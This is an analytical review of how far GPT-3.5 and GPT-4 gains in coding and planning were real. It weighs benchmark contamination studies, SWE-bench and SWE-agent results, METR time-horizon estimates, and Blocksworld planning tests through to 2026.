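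Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data for such problems, so *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) compares the models' performance on problems published before and after their training cutoff. For GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, that cutoff was September 2021, with minor exceptions, so the models could have seen the earlier problems but probably not the later ones. If they do worse on the later problems, and the problems are otherwise comparable, the likely explanation is contamination.

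Roberts and colleagues needed websites that had published problems steadily for years. They used 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used 765 problems from before the cutoff and 72 from after it from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They asked the March 2023 versions of both models, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, for a program on Codeforces but only for the final answer on Project Euler.

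A date comparison alone cannot show that a model had seen particular problems. Roberts and colleagues therefore also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub projects, as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the training data. They then fitted this equation, with separate coefficients for problems from before and after the cutoff:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × difficulty + b₂ × GitHub presence

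Here p is the probability of passing a test case, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. GitHub presence is the logarithm of the number of mentions. The odds ratio, e^b₂, is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when GitHub presence rises by one unit and difficulty stays the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

A fuller version of the study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, adds the overall pass rates. The pass rate here is the share of a problem's test cases that a program passes, so a program can earn partial credit. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

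| Measure | GPT-4, before cutoff | GPT-4, after cutoff | gpt-3.5-turbo, before cutoff | gpt-3.5-turbo, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces pass rate | 37% | 16% | 27% | 13% |
| Codeforces, odds ratio for GitHub presence | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Codeforces, odds ratio for difficulty | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.115 | 0.228 |
| Project Euler, odds ratio for GitHub presence | 1.478 | none solved | 1.277 (not significant) | none solved |

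Both models did less than half as well on the newer Codeforces problems. Among problems released before the training cutoff, they did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, but GPT-4 showed no such association for later problems. The evidence is weaker for gpt-3.5-turbo, because its confidence intervals from before and after the cutoff overlap and its Project Euler result could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

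The association on Codeforces is also small. If GPT-4 has a 37% chance of passing a test, an odds ratio of 1.045 raises it to about 38%. The much larger ratio on Project Euler makes sense because the model had to give a number without running any code, and for a difficult puzzle, remembering the published answer is often the only practical way to do that. Neither model solved any puzzles published after the cutoff.

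Roberts and colleagues checked whether the newer Codeforces problems differed from the older ones in topic or difficulty. They used a chi-squared test, which measures whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance, and found no significant difference. However, they describe using normalised counts, and their chi-squared values are so small that they seem to have tested proportions rather than raw counts. Multiplying their value for difficulty, 0.073, by the 1,378 newer problems gives about 100, which would be a highly significant difference. Part of the fall from 37% to 16% may therefore come from a changed mix of problems. The odds ratios for GitHub presence are less open to this objection because the equation already accounts for difficulty.

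Other results suggest that the models did more than recall solutions. Their pass rates were lower on harder problems, whether those were published before or after the training cutoff, as one would expect if the models were solving them with limited skill. When Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, their success was unrelated to how often the problem appeared on GitHub.

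The best evidence of real progress comes from a comparison with text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model. With a comparable prompt, its pass rate on Codeforces problems was below 1%, both before and after the cutoff. Its training data included a great deal of code, probably including many solutions to older Codeforces problems, but this helped little. On the newer problems, gpt-3.5-turbo passed 13% and GPT-4 passed 16%, a gain over text-davinci-002 that memorisation cannot easily explain. But GPT-4 led gpt-3.5-turbo by only three points on the newer problems, down from ten on the older ones.

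### Rewritten problems

A changed problem can also reveal memorisation, since a remembered solution no longer fits. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite HumanEval problems and called the result EvoEval. For example, a problem that asks for the number of vowels in a string becomes one that asks for the number of lowercase vowels. GPT-4 also wrote the reference solutions and tests, and the researchers checked each problem by hand.

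EvoEval has five sets of 100 problems in which the task itself changes. The table shows the percentage each model solved on the first attempt.

| Problem set | What changed | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | nothing | 76.8 | 82.3 |
| Subtle | one small requirement | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Tool use | a new task with helper functions supplied | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Creative | the task appears in an unusual story | 42.0 | 66.0 |
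| Difficult | extra requirements | 33.0 | 52.0 |
| Combine | two problems merged into one | 33.0 | 53.0 |

The low scores on the last two sets are weak evidence of memorisation, because those problems are harder. The Subtle set is more informative, since its problems are about as hard as the originals. Across the 51 models in the study, the average score was 24% lower on the Subtle problems than on the 100 originals they came from.

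Xia and colleagues also split 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each. GPT-4 solved 47 of the originals, but failed one of the smaller problems for ten of them. ChatGPT solved 33, but failed at least one of the smaller problems for 14 of them. A person who can write a whole program can usually write its parts, so the models may have memorised some of the original solutions. Unclear wording in the new problems could also explain the failures.

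GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 5.5 points on HumanEval and by an average of 14.6 points on the five altered sets. Memorisation of HumanEval would not produce a wider lead on the altered sets. But GPT-4 wrote the altered problems and their reference solutions, so their phrasing and assumptions may have favoured it.

### New problems every month

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoided that difficulty by using problems that people had written for contests on LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder. Each problem has a publication date, so researchers can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ended. The first version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest contest problems, which nearly every model failed.

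Some models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoffs. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 Turbo, also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, so contamination varied by website as well as by model.

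Jain and colleagues used only problems from September 2023 onwards for the comparisons below. The gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 versions date from March and June 2023, before these problems came out. The figures are pass@1 percentages, and the last column averages the three difficulty levels.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
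| gpt-4-0613 | 78.4 | 21.2 | 2.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 85.3 | 33.0 | 5.1 | 41.1 |

GPT-4 kept a clear lead over GPT-3.5 on problems it could not have seen. The lead averaged 13.1 points, close to the 12.4 that Zheng and colleagues measured between the models' March versions on HumanEval. Both models solved most of the easy problems but few of the others.

LiveCodeBench also showed that some models' HumanEval scores were misleading. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-trained coding model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8 on HumanEval+ but only 26.3 on a set of easy LiveCodeBench problems. Jain and colleagues found this pattern mostly in fine-tuned, openly available models. OpenAI's models did about equally well on both benchmarks, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of their HumanEval scores.

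### How much of the lead remains

The next table shows each model's lead in percentage points before and after a correction. Liu and colleagues corrected for weak tests, and Roberts and colleagues for problems the models might have seen.

| Lead | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT over CodeGen-16B | more tests | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4 over CodeGen-16B | more tests | 55.5 | 49.4 |
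| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | more tests | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo over text-davinci-002 | newer problems | more than 26 | more than 12 |
| GPT-4 over text-davinci-002 | newer problems | more than 36 | more than 15 |
| GPT-4 over gpt-3.5-turbo | newer problems | 10 | 3 |

The chat models lose only about a tenth of their lead over a model of Codex's strength when the tests are stricter. On newer Codeforces problems, their lead over text-davinci-002 shrinks by more than half, though they still pass over ten times as many test cases as text-davinci-002.

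LiveCodeBench comes closest to applying both corrections, because its problems are new and have more tests than HumanEval's. It included neither GPT-3 nor Codex, so no one has measured the full gain directly. But davinci solved no HumanEval problems and would probably have scored near zero on contest problems too. On that assumption, gpt-3.5-turbo's lead over GPT-3 on easy, unseen contest problems is about 53 points and GPT-4's is about 78. Their leads on HumanEval were about 54 and 66 points by Zheng and colleagues' scores, and about 73 and 88 by Liu and colleagues' scores on the original tests. On medium problems the leads shrink to about 9 and 21 points, and on hard ones they almost disappear. The gain in writing short, simple programs was therefore real. The corrections mainly weaken the claim that these models could solve difficult programming problems. They also make GPT-4's advantage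 over gpt-3.5-turbo less certain, since it was 13 points on LiveCodeBench but only three on the newer Codeforces problems.

### Contamination in 2026

The benchmarks that exposed these faults are now out of date too. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, HumanEval+ and version 6 of LiveCodeBench are now useful only for comparison with earlier work. The last published problem set for the related LiveCodeBench Pro is for July to September 2025, so anyone who wants unseen problems for a 2026 model has to collect them from later contests. Tests based on real software projects have the same weakness. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting one of them, SWE-bench Verified, because of contamination.

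The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four openly available base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved HumanEval problems and one to solve, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write out other HumanEval problems in the benchmark's order, with the reference solutions. One reproduced the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and reference solution. The last column gives the score with every leaked problem marked wrong.

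| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | HumanEval score | Score without leaked problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 98.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | – | – |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | – | – |

The score without leaked problems is a lower limit on a model's skill, because the model may be able to solve problems that it has also memorised. The leak rates can also be too low, so a low rate does not show that a model never saw the problems. ERNIE's rate, for example, is only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which poses the same problems as HumanEval but has rewritten reference solutions.

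Contamination also affects agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier experiment that slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. In another experiment, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, although the task never mentioned them.

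Memorised answers cannot account for every recent result, however, since the problems that NVIDIA's system solved at the 2026 informatics olympiad were new.

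## Did the coding skill extend to real software projects?

Professional programmers usually change existing programs and seldom write a single function from a complete description. The code sits in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every past change, and a popular project can have thousands of files. Whoever reports a fault describes what went wrong, often without knowing where in the code it happened. The programmer has to find the responsible code, change every affected place consistently, and leave everything else working. HumanEval and contest problems require none of this, because they are solved by writing new code from scratch.

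### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

To measure this kind of work, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Users of a project post issues, which report faults or request features. Programmers answer with pull requests, proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The researchers turned these records into tasks in four steps:

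1. **Selection.** From about 90,000 pull requests, they took those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests.
2. **Trial run.** They ran the new tests on the code before and after the human fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.
3. **The model's job.** The model receives the text of the issue and code from the repository as it stood before the fix. It must return a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.
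4. **Scoring.** A program applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the fault is gone. Others, typically about 50, passed before the change and must still pass. A single failure means that the task counts as unsolved.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The average human fix changes about 33 lines across three functions and one or two files.

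One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation for Python code. A user reported that Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, an open model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained to write patches, edited the correct function. But it made the function behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human programmer's fix checked the setting first. The model's patch fixed the reported case but broke the case where the setting was off, so it failed a hidden test.

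### The results for the 2023 models

A whole repository was far too long for any model's prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues chose which files to show. In the realistic condition, a search method called BM25 picked files that shared distinctive words with the issue. In the "oracle" condition, the model received exactly the files that the human programmer had changed. A third condition showed only the lines in those files that needed editing, with 15 lines on either side.

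Each model wrote one patch without running any code. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Version | Longest input (tokens) | Files found by search | Files from the human fix | Only the code near the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | – | 100,000 | 1.96 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-32k-0613 | 32,768 | – | about 1.7 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613 | 16,385 | 0.17 | about 0.5 | 1.1 |

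In the realistic condition, ChatGPT solved about four of the 2,294 tasks and Claude 2, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, solved 45. In a later test, GPT-4 Turbo solved about 30 (1.31%).

The oracle files fit in Claude 2's context window for 96% of the tasks, in GPT-4's for 84% and in ChatGPT's for only 58%. To save money, Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of the tasks in the oracle condition, so its 1.7% success rate represents only about ten solved tasks. All of them dated from before 2023, which may reflect contamination but could easily be chance. The sample contained only about 70 later tasks, of which GPT-4 would have solved one or two at the same success rate.

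Poor search explains part of the failure. In the setting that gave Claude 2 its best score, the search found at least one of the needed files for only 35% of the tasks. But supplying the right files raised its score to only 4.8%, so most of the failures had other causes. Formatting errors were one, since only about 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches, and about the same share of ChatGPT's, were well-formed enough to apply to the code. Of the GPT-4 Turbo patches that did apply, only about 5% solved the task.

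The models also attempted smaller changes than the tasks called for. Their patches rarely touched more than one file, although changing several files consistently is one of the skills that distinguish repository work from writing short functions. The patches that applied were on average much shorter than the human fixes for the same tasks. The models also tended to write basic Python from scratch when the project already had a suitable function.

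### GPT-4 with a command line

A human programmer who had to fix a fault in one attempt, without searching the code or running it, would also do badly. *SWE-agent* (2024) removed these limits by connecting a language model to a computer in a loop. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. The model can search the repository, open and edit files, run the program, read the error message and try again. It can submit the patch at any point.

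With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 1.31% when it answered once using files that a search had found. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from how it was used.

A smaller experiment separates two parts of that gain. It used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks:

| What GPT-4 Turbo worked with | Tasks solved | Percentage |
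|---|---|---|
| Files found by search, one answer | 8 | 2.7 |
| An ordinary command line | 33 | 11.0 |
| SWE-agent's own commands | 54 | 18.0 |

An ordinary command line, which let the model look around and test its work, quadrupled the score by itself. The rest of the gain came from commands designed for a language model. For example, SWE-agent's editor rejects any change that would make the file syntactically invalid and shows the model the error. Without this check, the score fell to 15.0%. When SWE-agent displayed whole files instead of 100 lines at a time, the score fell to 12.7%, which is consistent with Jimenez and colleagues' finding that models did worse when the prompt contained more irrelevant code.

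GPT-4 Turbo still had to choose what to search for, interpret the errors and write the patch itself, so the single-answer test had understated its skill. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, solved about 10.5% of the full benchmark with the same commands. It had beaten GPT-4 Turbo when each model had to give a single answer (3.8% against 1.3%), so writing a good patch in one attempt and working through a problem step by step are partly separate skills.

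The 2023 models' coding skill extended only weakly to real projects. With good tools, a GPT-4 model could repair about one in eight faults, mostly small ones, but someone else had to check which repairs worked. Without tools, gpt-3.5-turbo had almost no success.

### How long a task could they complete?

These models are hard to compare with those of 2026 on SWE-bench, because the early models score near the bottom and the recent ones near the top. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with a wider range, called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

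METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. For some tasks METR has no usable human times and relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

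p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a task of 30 minutes and a 20% chance on one of eight hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

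The next table combines two sets of estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares its original set of 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The figures for the three oldest models come from a copy of METR's data in *AI Doubling Rate*.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.4 seconds | – |
| davinci-002 | 8.9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 seconds | – |
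| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

On the original tasks, GPT-4's time horizon was about nine times GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5's was about four times davinci-002's. The dataset lists davinci-002 under May 2020, but that model is the later replacement for davinci, so its 8.9-second horizon is only a stand-in for GPT-3's. The GPT-3.5 entry is dated March 2022 and has no version name.

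METR's estimate of GPT-4's horizon is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the March 2023 version on the revised tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Within that range, where GPT-4 falls, a small difference in skill can therefore produce a large difference in horizon. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The ratios in the table may therefore understate progress since GPT-5 relative to earlier progress.

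METR's figures also show that changing the model had a far larger effect than changing the agent system. When METR ran the original tasks with two agent systems, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the first and 6.0 with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 270 minutes with the second system. Both systems let the model run commands, so this does not contradict the SWE-agent result. Giving GPT-4 Turbo a command line for the first time made a great difference, but most of the improvement since then has come from better models.

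### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 that seemed fair. The best score on it had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

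OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole set. But the 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved every task except those would score about 84%. Scores near 80% were therefore close to the limit of what the benchmark could measure fairly.

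Contamination raised scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix for some tasks, or exact details of it, from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name, which GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than having a change accepted. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or didn't follow the project's conventions. The patches of 2023 had the same weakness.

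OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's own checks found some contamination there too, although it was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix. SWE-bench Pro also relies on automatic tests, so its scores still don't show whether a maintainer would want the code.

### Software work in late 2026

Today's best models can do substantial work in real software projects if the task is well specified and a program can check the result. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is nearly 700 times GPT-4's horizon of 3.5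 minutes, although the tasks have changed since GPT-4 was measured.

The exact figure is less certain than the direction because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's earlier results depended on uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

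Models do less well when success depends on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, but they were too easy to show the limit of the model's ability. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

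Results from inside AI companies suggest that everyday work is harder for models than METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with extrapolations from METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam calculated that the length of real task the models complete 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated lengths were 41 and 33 times as long, or about six and nine hours. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a general index of model ability. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original ones. Real requests often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project, which METR deliberately left out of its self-contained tasks.

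In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's, rather than whether it passed a set of tests. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index includes design, architecture and video projects as well as software, so it does not measure programming alone, but the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

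Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

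## Could GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce valid plans unaided?

Early reports of planning by language models are hard to judge because most concerned household tasks, such as moving things around a kitchen, and people rated the plans only for plausibility. The prompts did not specify which actions were possible, so a plan could pass even if it included an impossible step.

Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and choosing and ordering those actions so that no step interferes with another. Language models do well at the first part because they have been trained on many descriptions of weddings and dinners. Writing a wedding plan or a recipe mostly tests this knowledge, so doing it well is weak evidence that a model can plan.

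In other early experiments, a person pointed out the flaws in a plan and asked again until the plan worked. That person may have been doing the planning. Valmeekam and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. To avoid both problems, they put all the actions and rules in the prompt, took the model's first answer and checked it with the plan validator VAL.

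### Results on Blocksworld and Logistics

The main test had 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The standard prompt gave the rules in English, one solved problem, and then the new problem. A second domain, Logistics, had 200 problems about delivering packages by truck within cities and by airplane between them.

The table shows how many problems each model solved with the standard prompt. The percentages are calculated from the counts because the paper misprints a few.

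| Model | Name in the paper | Blocksworld, out of 600 | Logistics, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | 6 (1.0%) | not tested |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruct-GPT3 | 41 (6.8%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| probably text-davinci-003 | Instruct-GPT3.5 | 54 (9.0%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | GPT-3.5 | 37 (6.2%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 206 (34.3%) | 28 (14.0%) |

The GPT-3.5 models solved more Blocksworld problems than davinci, but each solved fewer than 10%. ChatGPT did no better than the older text-davinci-002, despite scoring almost twice as high on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Most of the gain came with GPT-4, which solved more than five times as many problems as ChatGPT.

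In an earlier version of the study, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the older models davinci and text-davinci-002 also solved only the smaller problems. Neither model solved a problem with five blocks or produced a valid plan longer than eight steps. GPT-4, however, was not reliably better at problems with short solutions than at problems with long ones, which is unusual for a planner.

GPT-4 failed an easy Logistics problem in which an airplane and two packages were at the same airport and both packages had to go to another city. The solution was to load the packages, fly there and unload them. GPT-4 instead flew the airplane there empty and then tried to load the packages, which were still at the first airport. It seems to have copied the worked example it was given, where the plan correctly began with an empty flight because a package was waiting at the other airport.

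### How much the prompt mattered

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried prompts without an example and prompts written in PDDL, the formal planning language. In another version, they asked the model to write out the state before and after every action and explain why the action was allowed.

They then disguised Blocksworld by changing the names but not the logic. One version used misleading words, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony". The other used random strings of letters and digits. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises at the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular domain.

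The next table gives the number of problems GPT-4 solved with each prompt.

| Prompt | Blocksworld (600) | Logistics (200) | Misleading words (600) | Random strings (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one example | 206 | 28 | 26 | 12 |
| English, no example | 210 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| English, states written out | 214 | – | 54 | – |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 28 | 17 | – |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 11 | 3 | – |

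On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored about 34% with each of the three English prompts, so the result does not depend on one particular wording. With PDDL prompts, it scored only 12.5% with an example and 17.7% without one, even though they described the same problems more exactly. ChatGPT solved 12 of the 600 problems with either PDDL prompt.

Obfuscation had a much larger effect. With the standard prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell from 34.3% to 4.3% when misleading words disguised the problems and to 2.0% when random strings did. ChatGPT solved none of the disguised problems written in English and usually answered that they had no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning. Later experiments examined this inference more closely.

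### Fine-tuned GPT-3 and human planners

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned davinci on Blocksworld, using about 800 solved problems for training and another 200 or so to check progress. On the usual 600 test problems, the fine-tuned model solved 122, or 20.3%. They describe the effect of fine-tuning as limited, but the same model had solved only six (1%) before, and 122 is more than twice the best GPT-3.5 result. Fine-tuning therefore raised davinci's score on this test more than all the changes OpenAI made between davinci and ChatGPT, so the original 1% was a poor guide to what a model of its size could learn to do.

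To find out how hard the problems are for people, the researchers recruited 50 participants online and gave each a randomly chosen problem. Participants read the same rules as the models, worked through an example and earned a bonus for a valid plan. Thirty-nine (78%) succeeded, and 35 of those found the shortest possible plan without being asked to. The 11 who failed all included a step that the rules did not allow. In a later study, 39 of 49 people (80%) working without help succeeded.

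With only 50 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. Even the lower figure is nearly twice GPT-4's.

### Related skills and types of failure

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned these experiments into a public benchmark with about 26,250 prompts. It tests plan writing and related skills, such as predicting a plan's result or revising a plan after something unexpected happens. The researchers later added GPT-4's results. The table below gives percentages of Blocksworld problems, with the davinci scores taken from the earlier version of the planning study.

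| Task | davinci | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 1.0 | 6.8 | 34.3 |
| Write a plan with the lowest cost | 0.3 | 5.8 | 33.0 |
| Decide whether a plan works and, if not, explain why | – | 12.0 | 58.7 |
| Give the state that a plan leads to | – | 0.7 | 31.8 |
| Revise a plan after an unexpected change | 7.8 | 6.7 | 48.2 |
| Apply the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 6.6 | 9.8 | 28.2 |
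| Reuse the first part of the example plan | 0.0 | 17.0 | 65.3 |
| Repeat the example plan when the goals are reordered | 76.7 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Repeat it when the goal is less detailed | 67.8 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| Repeat it when the goal is more detailed | 20.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |

The last three tasks only require the model to copy the example plan. Davinci could already do this fairly often, and GPT-4 beat text-davinci-002 on only one of the three. GPT-4's large gains were on tasks that can't be solved by copying, so they are better evidence of progress in planning. Yet it gave the correct final state for only about a third of the plans it read, all of which could be carried out, and a model that makes mistakes about what actions do will have trouble putting them in the right order.

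Valmeekam and colleagues also checked GPT-4's plans under two relaxations of the rules. The first ignores everything an action makes false. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table and the goal is A on B and B on C. A plan that stacks A on B and then picks up B is normally invalid, because A is in the way. Under this relaxation, B still counts as clear after A is stacked on it, so the plan passes. The second relaxation ignores preconditions, so any action is allowed at any time.

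With both relaxations, a plan passes if each part of the goal was true at the start or becomes true at some point. About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans failed even this test. These plans left out an action that the goal required, so the order of the steps was only part of the problem.

### Two readings of GPT-4's 34%

GPT-4's Blocksworld score looks like an important advance when compared with the scores of earlier models. All the models received the same prompt and problems, and VAL checked their plans by the same rules. Davinci solved 1% of the problems, and no GPT-3.5 model solved more than 9%. Plans earn no partial credit, so GPT-4 had to get every step right in each of the 206 problems it solved.

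Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise the failures instead. GPT-4 failed about two-thirds of the problems, and did far worse when the researchers changed the notation or the names. The problems are small and most people can solve them. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, found the shortest solutions in an average of 0.15 seconds.

The comparison with people is not perfectly even, because participants could use pen and paper and correct a draft before submitting it, while GPT-4 could not revise a step once it had written it. Prompting GPT-4 to write out every state gave it something like scratch paper, but it then solved only eight more problems.

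The comparison between models matters more for deciding what was new, and it shows a large gain that came mainly with GPT-4. GPT-4 was still not a dependable planner, and a user who could not check its plans would have been wrong to trust them, even for arranging three blocks on a table.

### Trips, meetings and calendars

Blocksworld is artificial, so a model might do better on problems that resemble everyday life. Two 2024 benchmarks tested this with everyday tasks whose answers a program can check.

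Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, wrote 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The model can use six search tools to look up flights, restaurants, hotels and other information in a database of about four million records. Its plan must satisfy two kinds of constraints:

- **Common sense.** There are eight rules. For example, the plan may not repeat a restaurant, invent a hotel or book fewer nights than a hotel requires.
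- **The traveller's demands.** These always include a budget and may include a type of room, a cuisine or a ban on flying.

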